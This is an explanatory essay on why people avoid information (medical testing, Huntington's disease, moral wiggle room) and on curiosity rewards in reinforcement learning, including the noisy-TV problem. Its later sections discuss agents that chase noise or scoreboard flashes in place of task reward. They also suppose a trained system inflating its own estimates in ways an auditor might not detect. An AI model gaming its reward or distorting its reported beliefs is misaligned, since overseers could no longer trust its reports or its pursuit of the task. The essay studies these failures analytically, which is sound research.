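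People differ in whether they prefer to learn a result all at once or in pieces. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, about half of the participants chose to learn the result of a lottery in pieces over a few days. Golman and colleagues argue that aversion to bad news would lead people to avoid information far more than researchers observe. In one study, participants paid to learn which of several situations they were in, even though the same choice was best in all of them.

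### What Eliaz and Spiegler proved

A patient might want medical tests, the more accurate the better, when fairly sure of being healthy, but avoid them when fairly sure of being ill. Eliaz and Spiegler proved that models of anticipatory feelings like Caplin and Leahy's cannot explain this pattern if the patient updates by Bayes' rule. The result is surprising because the patient seems to be protecting a pleasant belief, which such models ought to explain.

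Eliaz and Spiegler model a person who gets utility $u(p)$ from the belief $p$ held after seeing a test result, and who chooses the test with the highest expected utility. The function $u$ can be any continuous function, and it can include the benefit of any action the person takes afterwards. Eliaz and Spiegler ask which patterns of choice among tests, across every possible prior, some $u$ could produce.

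Their first result is that we cannot tell from such choices which beliefs a person likes. Adding any multiple of $p$ to $u$ leaves every choice among tests the same, because by the martingale property the added term has the same expected value whichever test the person takes. For example, an agent with the reward $\sqrt{p}$ would rather be certain of the good state than of the bad one. An agent with the reward $\sqrt{p} - 2p$ has the opposite preference, since certainty of the good state gives it −1 and certainty of the bad state gives it 0. Yet the two agents make the same choices among tests, and with a prior of 0.5 each loses 0.207 by taking a perfect test.

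The second result rules out preferences like the patient's. If a perfect test beats every other test for people who are nearly certain of one state, it must be at least as good as every other test at every prior. Likewise, if it loses to every other test for those people, it must be no better than any other test at any prior. The proof uses the freedom to add a constant and a multiple of $p$ to make both certainties worth 0. A perfect test always ends in one certainty or the other, so it is then worth 0 at every prior.

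A patient who is 99% sure of being healthy could take a blurred test that confirms health 98 times in 100 and otherwise leaves the patient 50% sure. This test is worth $0.02\,u(0.5)$. If the patient prefers the perfect test, $u(0.5)$ cannot be above 0. Other blurred tests lead to other beliefs, so by the same argument $u$ cannot be above 0 anywhere. But then someone who is almost sure of being ill would also have no reason to turn down the perfect test.

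This theorem compares the perfect test with every other test, so it does not rule out a patient whose choice depends on the prior when the only options are the perfect test or nothing. Let $u(p) = p(1-p)(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the chance of being healthy. At $p$ = 0.8, staying ignorant is worth −0.096, so the patient takes the perfect test. At $p$ = 0.2, ignorance is worth 0.096, so the patient refuses. Offering more tests would reveal that this patient avoids some information even when optimistic. Even when 99% sure of being healthy, the patient would prefer a test that reports either "healthy" or "probably ill" to one that could report "ill" for certain. Golman and colleagues summarise the theorem as implying that a dislike of information cannot depend on prior beliefs, which is more than it proves. A field study that offers people a single test therefore cannot refute the model.

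The third result concerns biased sources. A left-leaning reader may prefer a newspaper that reports all the news favouring the left and only some of the news favouring the right to a neutral paper, and a neutral paper to a right-leaning one. No $u$ can produce this ranking at every prior above one half, even when the biases are small. Suppose the reader gives the left's view a probability of 0.6, and the left-leaning paper supports that view whenever it is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Good news then arrives 68% of the time, compared with 60% from a paper that is always correct, but it raises the reader's belief only to 0.88 instead of 1. A Bayesian reader discounts good news in exact proportion to how often it comes. Eliaz and Spiegler think the intuition that people would enjoy a biased paper comes from counting the extra good news and forgetting this discount.

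By the curvature rule, the model can still explain people who dislike information at every prior or who like it at every prior. It cannot easily explain a person whose attitude to full information changes with what they already believe.

### Ways around the result

Eliaz and Spiegler consider three fixes: dropping expected utility, letting utility depend on the prior as well as the new belief, and dropping Bayes' rule. They favour dropping Bayes' rule. They argue that letting utility depend on the prior only moves the problem one step earlier, because today's prior is yesterday's posterior. They add that no experiment can compare how a person feels about the same belief reached from two different priors, which leaves the theory flexible enough to fit anything.

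Dillenberger and Raymond include the prior in utility anyway, and answer the second complaint by working out what such a theory forbids. For example, a patient who prefers test A to test B must still prefer A when a coin toss may replace either one with test C. But including the prior in utility is not enough to produce Eliaz and Spiegler's patient. In the job example, hearing everything at once lowers utility by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 both for an applicant with an 80% chance and for one with a 20% chance, so a pessimist has no more reason than an optimist to avoid the news.

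Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In their theory, a person is aware of a limited number of questions, and utility depends on what the person believes about each question and how much attention it gets. An *information gap* is a question the person is aware of but cannot answer. Gaps are unpleasant, and curiosity is the wish to close them. Learning an answer also draws attention to it, especially if it is surprising, so people seek answers to questions they like thinking about and avoid answers to questions they don't.

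A stripped-down version shows how both motives can exist in one person. Let $p$ be the chance of a good answer. Dwelling on a good answer is worth 1 and on a bad one −1, each bit of uncertainty costs 0.2, and learning the answer raises attention by half. The expected gain from learning it is then

$$0.5\,(2p-1) + 0.2\,H(p)$$

| Chance of a good answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of attention | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
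| Effect of closing the gap | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Total gain from learning | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.16 |

The person is curious when good and bad news are equally likely, but avoids the answer once the chance of good news falls below about 0.32. The theorem does not apply because someone who has just learned bad news attends to it more than someone who has known it for years. The utility of a belief therefore depends on how the person reached it.

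Brunnermeier and Parker's 2005 model abandons Bayes' rule and assumes that people hold whatever beliefs serve them best overall. Optimistic beliefs are pleasant, but people make worse decisions when they act on them. Once people learn the truth, they can no longer believe something nicer. They therefore avoid a test to stay optimistic, whereas people in Golman and Loewenstein's model avoid it so as not to dwell on the result.

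### How common is avoidance?

The largest count so far is by Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*. They pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. Overall, 30.3% of participants avoided medical information or were likely to, with a 95% confidence interval of 26.5% to 34.1%. The rates differed by disease:

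| Disease | Avoided or likely to avoid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8–35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3–34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6–38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0–54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8–80.7% |

Avoidance seems to be more common where treatment is less effective, as Chen's model of testing would predict. But the intervals overlap, and the figure for Alzheimer's comes from three studies. Golman and colleagues report clearer evidence from an experiment in which researchers varied whether a condition was treatable. The share of people willing to take a test rose from 33–47% without a treatment to 80–93% with one.

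The 30% from Offer and colleagues counts anyone who delays seeing a doctor, refuses a test or fails to return for a result. People do these things for many reasons, so the figure is not the share of people with a stake in their beliefs. Those without health insurance avoided information slightly more often, which suggests that cost matters. Distrust of the medical system also correlated with avoidance (0.25), and a patient who doubts the test or the doctor has less practical use for the result. The strongest correlation, 0.36, was with stigma, though it came from only three studies. Stigma involves how other people will react, so it resembles the seller's worry about buyers more than a private dread.

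Anxiety correlated only weakly with avoidance (0.14), and perceived threat had no overall correlation with it. Individual studies of perceived threat ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, however, so the overall figure may be weak evidence against theories based on fear. Chen distinguishes patients whom a grim outlook leads to get tested from those it leads to avoid the test. These opposite responses would cancel out in an average, although the pooled data cannot show that they did. Golman and colleagues cite a survey that asked people at high risk of HIV directly about their motives. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never returned for the result, and 23% of that group said they were afraid of it. About 4% of everyone tested therefore said fear kept them away.

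Studies give better evidence that people care about their own beliefs when avoiding a fact costs them money. Golman and colleagues call avoidance "active" only when people know that a fact is available and would decline it even if it were free. They describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff in which participants could learn whether they had either of two herpes viruses. Of the participants, 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the type most people considered milder, and 16% did so for the sexually transmitted type. Everyone who avoided the result for the milder type also avoided the other.

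Another experiment in the review, by Eil and Rao, suggests that people avoid facts more when they expect bad news. Participants took an IQ test or had others rate their looks, and then received a first hint about their score. Those with disappointing hints were less likely to want the full result, and some paid not to see it. Investors similarly log in to their retirement accounts more often after the market has risen. They also log in repeatedly at weekends, when the market is closed and a second look shows nothing new. Those repeat visits are hard to explain if only beliefs matter, and they support Golman and Loewenstein's emphasis on attention.

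### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a fatal, incurable brain disorder, and anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test available since 1993 shows for certain whether a person carries the gene. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, followed 1,001 people at risk who were untested when they joined the study. Over about ten years, roughly 7% took the test, and only 5% did so before showing signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the required consultations.

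These people were also far too optimistic. At each visit, an investigator examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the assessment. Untested people with unmistakable signs put their own chance of having the gene at 52% on average, and 11% said they had no chance of having it. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as people who knew they did not, but people who were uncertain retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not carry it. Their retirement decisions fit their stated optimism, which makes it less likely that they were only pretending for the interviewer.

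Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Let $p$ be the true chance of carrying the gene, $\Omega$ the loss to a carrier from living as if healthy, and $\delta$ the weight on pleasant anticipation. Being healthy and living accordingly is worth 1, and being ill and living accordingly is worth 0. An untested person believes in good health and acts on it. For people who turn out to be healthy, the test changes nothing, since they already held the right belief and made the right plans. For carriers, it saves $\Omega$ by correcting their plans and takes away $\delta$ in hope. The test is therefore worth

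$$p\,(\Omega - \delta)$$

before any fee. If anticipation matters at least as much as good planning, the person will refuse the test at any risk level, even if it is free. If it matters a little less, the test has some value, but a small fee or inconvenience may be enough to deter the person. With $\Omega$ = 0.5, $\delta$ = 0.3 and $p$ = 0.5, the test is worth 0.10. Without anticipation it would be worth 0.25.

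The formula also predicts that people at higher risk will test more, because living as if healthy becomes a worse mistake. They did test more, whereas gloomier investors and gloomier participants in the IQ experiment looked less. However, the model fits the data poorly near certainty. Above some level of risk, an untested person stops living as if healthy and keeps only part of the hope. That level is 0.725 if a healthy person who lives as if ill also loses 0.5. Above it, the value of the test falls, reaching zero at about 0.91. But in the data, people with unmistakable signs were the most likely to test, and Oster and colleagues need an extension of the model to cover tests that confirm what a patient more or less knows.

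The 7% testing rate also seems inconsistent with the 40% avoidance rate that Offer and colleagues report for the same disease. This is probably partly because Offer and colleagues also count people's answers about what they would do, and Oster and colleagues note that people usually show much more interest in a hypothetical test than in a real one.

### The moral wiggle room game

People may also avoid facts about how their choices affect others. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a player chooses between option A, which pays the player $6, and option B, which pays $5. One option gives a stranger $1 and the other gives the stranger $5, but the player doesn't know which is which unless they click to find out, which is free. Many players take the $6 without clicking, and as a group they behave more selfishly than players who see all the payoffs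 from the start. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same main title, confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how much of this ignorance comes from people protecting their self-image. In three online studies with smaller stakes, 65% to 72% of players did not look. About a third chose the selfish option when they knew it would hurt the stranger, compared with 53% to 59% when they could avoid finding out. Exley and Kessler then gave the player's payoff to a third person, so that players had nothing to gain from option A and no selfishness to hide, but 52% to 55% still did not look. In a fourth study, with students playing for the original stakes, the same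 change lowered the rate from 62% to 41%. Self-image accounts for at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance, less than half the estimate from the usual method of comparison.

Much of the rest seems to depend on how the choice is laid out. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied what happened if players did nothing:

| What the player had to do | Remained ignorant |
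|---|---|
| Click to learn the stranger's payoffs | 45% |
| Click either way | 25% |
| Click to remain ignorant | 3% |

The drop to 3% has two possible explanations. Players may fail to look because they are lazy, confused or not paying attention, in which case few of them wanted to be ignorant. Or they may want ignorance but find it embarrassing to ask for. Exley and Kessler's results suggest that laziness or inattention explains at least a good part of the drop. Even among players who had no conflict of interest because their own money was not involved, ignorance fell from 45% to 20% when they had to choose explicitly whether to look.

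In these experiments, people often stay ignorant when that is the easy option, but much less often when they must pay or ask to. The populations and facts differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 3% who clicked to stay ignorant and the 5% to 16% who gave up $10 are probably better estimates of how many people strongly want not to know than the 30% in the medical studies.

### What could carry over to an artificial agent?

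An artificial agent whose reward is concave in its belief will behave like Caplin and Leahy's patient, even if it feels no dread. An agent can also be made averse to bad news. Suppose a designer scores an agent on changes in its own forecast of success and, to discourage overconfidence, counts each fall twice as much as a rise. Like the job applicant, the agent would do better to skip progress reports and learn the result all at once.

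Eliaz and Spiegler's results apply to any agent that updates by Bayes' rule and earns a reward that depends only on its latest belief. They imply that an auditor who watches such an agent choose among tests may learn the curvature of its reward, but not which outcome it would prefer to believe in.

Brunnermeier and Parker's mechanism also requires the agent to be able to change its beliefs without evidence. A planner that computes its beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot do this. A trained system that produces its own estimates and earns reward for them might be able to, because training could raise the estimates directly. The system could then come to act on inflated estimates and lose reward whenever an accurate report corrected them, much like the untested people in the Huntington's study.

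The other human causes depend on more specific features. A program can have a form of curiosity, because it assigns a penalty to uncertainty, without giving extra attention to painful answers. It also need not have a self-image to protect. If it compares expected values exactly, a preselected option should affect its choice only when two options are tied, so it should not show anything like the fall from 45% to 3% that Grossman found. This is less certain for language models, which learn from text written by people and could pick up human habits of avoidance without the motives behind them. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens.

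## Why do curious agents get stuck watching noise?

An agent rewarded for being surprised can keep earning that reward indefinitely from a source of randomness. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after the usual example of an agent that stops exploring a building because it has found a television showing static. The agent gives up other rewards for facts it can't use, even to improve its own predictions. People who refuse a medical test have the opposite fault, because they turn down a fact that would help them.

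### Why designers add curiosity

A reinforcement-learning agent improves by repeating what has earned reward, so it can't improve until it has earned some. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues put an agent in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was one point for finding a vest. The agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing, and each attempt ended after 2,100 steps. When it started 270 well-chosen steps from the vest, a standard learning algorithm scored 0%, because random wandering almost never got that far.

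The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known example of this difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, it was the only game on which DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, scored 0% of the human average. Agents that use simple exploration strategies rarely reach more than a few of the first level's 24 rooms.

A designer could place small rewards along the route, but would have to know the route and repeat the work for every new task. A curiosity reward doesn't require knowing the route, because the agent computes it from its own predictions.

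### Reward for being wrong

Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first version around 1990 and published it in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The agent has a controller that chooses actions and a world model that predicts what the agent will observe next. The world model learns to reduce its *prediction error*, the gap between what it predicted and what the agent then observed. The controller receives that error as its reward. A later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), describes the two as opponents because the controller is rewarded for the error that the world model learns to reduce.

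In a predictable environment, this contest makes the agent explore. The world model predicts poorly in an unfamiliar room, so the controller goes there. The visits supply data that improves the predictions, so the reward disappears. The controller then becomes "bored" with the room, in Schmidhuber's word, and looks for another.

Schmidhuber soon described the flaw as well, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). If part of the environment is random, the world model will keep making errors there and the controller will keep earning reward for them, even though the model cannot improve. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error. But improvement is hard to measure in a large network, and Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. They went back to rewarding prediction error and tried to change what the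 agent had to predict.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it has to predict every pixel, it will always be wrong about the leaves, and so always curious about them. Pathak and colleagues divide the things that can change an agent's view into those it controls, those it cannot control but that affect it (such as a car with another driver), and those that do neither, such as the leaves. They wanted the agent to predict the first two and ignore the third. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, learns to do this in four steps:

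1. An *encoder* turns the agent's views before and after an action, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, into two lists of numbers, or *features*, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$. In the Doom maze each list had 288 numbers.
2. An *inverse model* looks at both lists and guesses which action, $a_t$, the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to make this guess more accurate.
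3. A *forward model* takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action, and predicts the next features. Its prediction is $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The agent's curiosity reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, times a scaling factor:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The agent maximises the sum of this reward and any reward from the task. For example, suppose there are two features and η is 1. If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the result is (0.8, 0.1), the reward is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. After more visits, the model might predict (0.7, 0.1) for the same result, and the reward falls to 0.005.

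The inverse model affects the reward only indirectly, by determining what the features contain. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which extends the design, notes that in ICM only the inverse model's error trains the encoder. An encoder trained only on the forward model's error could reduce that error to zero by giving every view the same features, and the agent would then receive no curiosity reward.

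In the Doom maze, the curious agent scored 100% when it started 270 steps from the goal. When it started 350 steps away, it got a perfect score in about two-thirds of its runs, while an agent that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. In Super Mario Bros., with no reward from the game, the curious agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge enemies, possibly because dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict. It never got past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump, so it never saw anything beyond the pit to be curious about.

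In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. Agents with ICM-style features collected more game reward than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Their explanation is that game designers lead successful players through new scenes, so novelty and progress tend to coincide.

When seeking novelty didn't advance the game, the agents still sought novelty. In two-player Pong, with curious agents controlling both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned. In a bowling game, a curious agent did better than agents trained on the score. OpenAI suspects this was because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike. A curious agent's high score is therefore poor evidence that it is pursuing the score.

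### Which noise do the features filter out?

Pathak and colleagues tested their filter by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score in the Doom maze when it started 270 steps from the vest. The pixel-predicting agent, which had managed the same task without the noise, struggled. The noise flickers regardless of what the agent does, so it doesn't help the inverse model predict which action the agent took, and training doesn't push the encoder to keep it.

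The agent can still be rewarded for noise that its own actions trigger, so Pathak and colleagues went too far when they concluded from the same reasoning that it would get no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states. Suppose the agent has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel. If the screen shows a dog before the action and a cat after it, the agent almost certainly pressed the button. The picture therefore helps the inverse model infer the action, so training pushes the encoder to keep it. The forward model must then predict which picture comes next, but it can't because the channel is random, and the agent is rewarded for the prediction error.

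In principle, the encoder could avoid even this problem. It receives the last four frames together, so it could record only that the picture has just changed, which is perfectly predictable from the button press. But it isn't trained to discard the rest of the picture.

Burda and colleagues warn that the filter may also remove important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, another driver's car is the kind of thing Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep, but the inverse model may not need to represent it until it gets in the way.

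### The noisy-TV problem in numbers

The cleanest measure of surprise is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. Take a screen that shows one of eight images at random at every step. The best possible model gives each image a probability of 1/8, so each one brings $-\log_2(1/8)$ = 3 bits of surprise. The images never become less surprising. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching for ever is worth

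$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 3 = \frac{3}{1-0.99} = 300$$

In a maze with 40 rooms, suppose the agent initially thinks each room is equally likely to look any of 32 ways, so its first visit to a room brings 5 bits of surprise. Later visits earn nothing because the agent already knows the room. The whole maze is worth at most 40 × 5 = 200 bits, and less once we discount the later rooms. If the agent enters the first room at once and then finds a new one every ten steps, the maze is worth about 51 bits.

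The agent can explore first and watch afterwards. If its remote control works anywhere and a new room is only one step away, it should visit the room, because the room gives 5 bits and a step of watching gives only 3. But if every new room takes two steps to reach, two steps of watching give 6 bits and a room gives 5, so the best plan is to start watching immediately and never stop.

Familiarity with the possible outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may have seen every show on every channel and still not know which will come up next. A better world model doesn't solve it either because, as Burda and colleagues note, the expected reward under a perfect model still equals the entropy of whatever happens next. For eight equally likely images, that is 3 bits. A worse model would get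 more reward. If it wrongly gave one image a probability of 1/2 and split the rest equally among the other seven, the average surprise would rise to about 3.46 bits.

The agent that watches the screen is maximising its reward correctly, so the fault is in the objective. The designer wanted the agent to learn about the maze, and used surprise as a measure of learning. But surprise combines *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data can remove, with *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness and which no data can remove. Surprise tracks learning while the agent explores rooms, but not while it watches the screen. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error, of which only the first is a good reason to explore: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training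 that fails to find the best model.

Giving curiosity less weight can help only after the agent has found the goal of the maze. If each bit of surprise is worth $w$ points and the goal is worth 1 point, then until the agent finds the goal, its only rewards come from the screen and the rooms. $w$ multiplies both, so changing it does not make the rooms more attractive than the screen. To an agent that knows about the goal, reaching it from 350 steps away is worth $0.99^{350}$, or about 0.03 points. If reaching the goal ends the attempt, the agent will prefer it to endless watching only if $w$ is below about 0.0001.

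Most real systems, including those in the *Large-Scale Study*, reward squared error instead of bits, which changes which facts an agent seeks. Suppose a channel shows one of two pictures at random, and the encoder represents them as 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 at every step. If the encoder represented them as 0 and 0.1, the error would be only 0.0025, although each picture would still carry 1 bit. These agents therefore seek pictures whose encodings are far apart, which are not necessarily the most informative ones.

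Squared error can even make a curious agent avoid information. Suppose a small light beside the first channel shows, one step ahead, which picture is coming, and the encoder describes the light as 0 or 0.1. An agent that looks at the light earns 0.0025 from it and nothing from the picture, which it can now predict. An agent that looks away earns 0.25 from the picture. This agrees with the curvature rule, because the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the second picture, and this function is concave. An agent rewarded in bits would be indifferent, because the light would surprise it as much as the picture would have without the light. This avoidance follows from the formula and is not an experimental finding.

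### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in ordinary games, so for the *Large-Scale Study* they built a 3D maze with nine rooms to demonstrate it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and nothing else earned any.

The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with it, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tried two kinds of features, ICM's and those of an untrained random network. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", but that agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

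Later accounts made the result sound more absolute. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) write in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent learns to switch channels forever. The original curves support a weaker claim, because they plot the agent's task reward rather than the time it spent at the television, and most average only three runs. The extra action could also explain some of the delay, since an agent choosing at random among five actions instead of four uses the remote control a fifth of the time.

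The runs that succeeded suggest that the objective may not be the only cause. If the reward was the same in every run and some agents settled on the goal, the goal may have offered more reward than the television. In that case, the agents that stayed at the television were not maximising their reward. They had found a steady source of reward and never discovered the better one. An agent rewarded only for surprise is different, because the television is its best option.

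### Noise the agent sees and noise it triggers

Savinov and colleagues found better evidence of attraction without adding a television, by testing ICM in standard 3D mazes where every agent carries a gadget that fires at walls. The gadget was useless for the task, but the curious agent fired it until it ran out of ammunition. When they removed the task reward, the area the agent covered first rose and then fell during training. Its final coverage score was 72, compared with 191 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity. The fall suggests that the agent was learning to stay put rather than merely failing to learn.

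The gadget's effects were not random. Savinov and Lillicrap think an agent could in theory predict what happens when it fires at a wall, but only with more physics than the agent knows. Effects that are too complicated for the agent's model to predict trap it just as a noisy television does. Removing the gadget did not solve the problem. The curious agent then scored 87, compared with 217 for the agent without curiosity. From the videos, Savinov and colleagues guess that the curious agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

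They also tested directly whether it matters who causes the noise. They covered a quarter of the agent's view with random static. In one version the static changed at every step, and in the other it changed only when the agent used a special action. These are the average task rewards:

| | No static | Static the agent only sees | Static the agent triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ICM | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
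| Without curiosity | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |

The curious agent's reward fell by 68% both with static it could not affect and with static it could. If ICM's features had worked as intended, only the second kind should have hurt it. But the agent without curiosity also lost 57% and 64%, and it could not have been attracted to the static because it earns nothing for surprise. Most of the damage probably came from the static making the maze harder to learn from. A drop in task reward is therefore weak evidence of attraction unless the experiment includes an agent without curiosity. The nine-room maze did not allow that comparison, because the agent without curiosity never found the goal, even without a television.

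*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) measured exploration by counting how many different states an agent visited. In simple grid mazes, an agent rewarded for prediction error explored well, and better than an agent with no curiosity. After the researchers added a noisy television that the agent could trigger, the prediction-error agent no longer explored much of the maze. An agent that subtracted its estimate of the randomness from its prediction error still did.

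Ordinary games can also contain noise that the agent triggers. Researchers often make Atari games repeat the agent's last action at random instead of carrying out the new one, which stops agents from memorising a sequence of moves. OpenAI found that this also makes moving between rooms unpredictable, so a doorway can reward a curious agent in the same way as a remote control.

### Is this compulsive behaviour?

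OpenAI compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Both keep returning to a chance event that teaches them nothing. But we usually call gambling compulsive when it harms something else the gambler cares about. An agent rewarded only for surprise has no other goal to harm, and would gain nothing by leaving. The comparison fits better when the agent also has a task, because watching the screen then reduces its task reward. Even then, the agent would move on if the channels came up in a fixed order that its model could learn, because the reward for watching would disappear.

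These experiments are now old, but researchers still propose remedies, such as *Curiosity-Critic* (2026). The agents were small networks that began with no knowledge and kept updating a world model as they acted. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's language-model agents are not curious in this sense. Their weights stay fixed while they work, and they do not choose actions by how much their predictions are likely to improve. Such an agent gets no reward from a noisy screen while it works, so if it chases useless facts, the cause must be something else, perhaps its training or its instructions.

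## Which curiosity rewards resist noise?

Rewarding an agent for surprise rewards it for noise as well as for learning, so researchers have instead tried rewarding novelty, information about how the world works, prediction error beyond what noise is expected to cause, prediction error that remains in hindsight, or improvement in the agent's predictions.

Three screens show how these rewards differ. At every step each one displays one of two pictures, which the agent's model encodes as 0 and 1:

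- The random screen chooses its picture by a fair coin toss.
- The easy puzzle repeats a fixed sequence of eight pictures, which the model can learn.
- The hard puzzle also follows a fixed rule, but the rule is a cipher-strength number generator that the model cannot learn.

If the agent's reward is its squared prediction error, every screen gives 0.25 per step at first, like the two-picture television channel described earlier. The easy puzzle stops giving reward once the model has learned the sequence, while the other two give 0.25 per step forever. A designer would want the agent to stay with the easy puzzle until it has learned the sequence, and then look elsewhere.

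### Novelty

Random network distillation, or RND, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not ask the agent to predict what comes next. It uses a neural network $f$ with random weights that never change, and trains a second network $\hat f$ to copy its output on everything the agent sees. The reward for seeing $x$ is the copying error:

$$r = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

The second network copies the first well on familiar pictures and badly on unfamiliar ones. In a test on images of handwritten digits, its error on a digit fell as it trained on more examples of that digit. Noise should not keep the error high, because the first network always gives the same output for the same picture. A weak model should not keep it high either, because the designer can make the second network large enough to copy the first.

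On Montezuma's Revenge, with the agent's actions randomly repeated, RND scored an average of 8,152. The average human scores 4,753, and the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward scored 2,497. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation scored 400, because it kept crossing back and forth between two rooms.

In front of the three screens, an RND agent soon knows both pictures and loses interest in all the screens. It doesn't get stuck watching the noise, but it may also leave the easy puzzle before learning the sequence, because RND rewards it for seeing unfamiliar pictures and not for knowing their order.

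The reward fails when noise keeps producing new pictures. A black-and-white screen of only 200 pixels can show about $10^{60}$ of them, so static practically never repeats. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this in MiniGrid, a simple world of connected rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. The RND agent explored well without this noise and poorly with it. RND agents also got trapped in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when an added action replaced the game's picture with random photographs.

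An episodic memory rewards novelty more directly. The agent stores what it has seen and gets more reward the further a new observation is from the nearest one in memory. Savinov and Lillicrap measure that distance with a network trained to predict whether two observations occurred close together in time. A television with a few channels stops being rewarding once every show is in memory, even if the order stays random. But static remains rewarding because each frame is new. As *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out, noisy regions are a reliable source of novelty as well as surprise.

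### Information about the rules

A designer can also reward information gain about the rules that govern the world. If $q(m)$ is the probability the agent gave to rule $m$ before an observation, and $p(m)$ the probability it gives afterwards, the reward is

$$r = \sum_m p(m)\log_2\frac{p(m)}{q(m)}$$

An agent that knows the random screen is a fair coin learns nothing about its rule by watching it. If the easy puzzle's 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences are equally likely, the agent gains 1 bit at each of the first eight steps and nothing after that. For an ideal agent, the hard puzzle is a longer version of the easy one, worth 128 bits in total if its generator depends on a 128-bit key. A real model that can't represent the generator treats the pictures as coin tosses and gains nothing.

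*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares several rewards on a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but turns off a display of random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. Play keeps the display on. An agent rewarded for surprise always chooses play, and so does one rewarded for rare observations if the run is long enough. An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection, provided it discounts later rewards.

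The logarithm in the formula matters. In another of their examples, one option reveals four coin tosses at once, while the other reveals three tosses one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain gives the first option 4 bits and the second 3 bits. If the designer instead adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, learning all four tosses at once scores 1.875, while each toss learned separately scores 1, for a total of 3. The agent then prefers the option that reveals fewer tosses, because that option spreads them over more steps.

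No one can compute exact beliefs over all the rules that a large neural network might represent. A common approximation is to train several networks on the same data and reward the agent where they disagree:

$$r = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f_i(s,a)\big]$$

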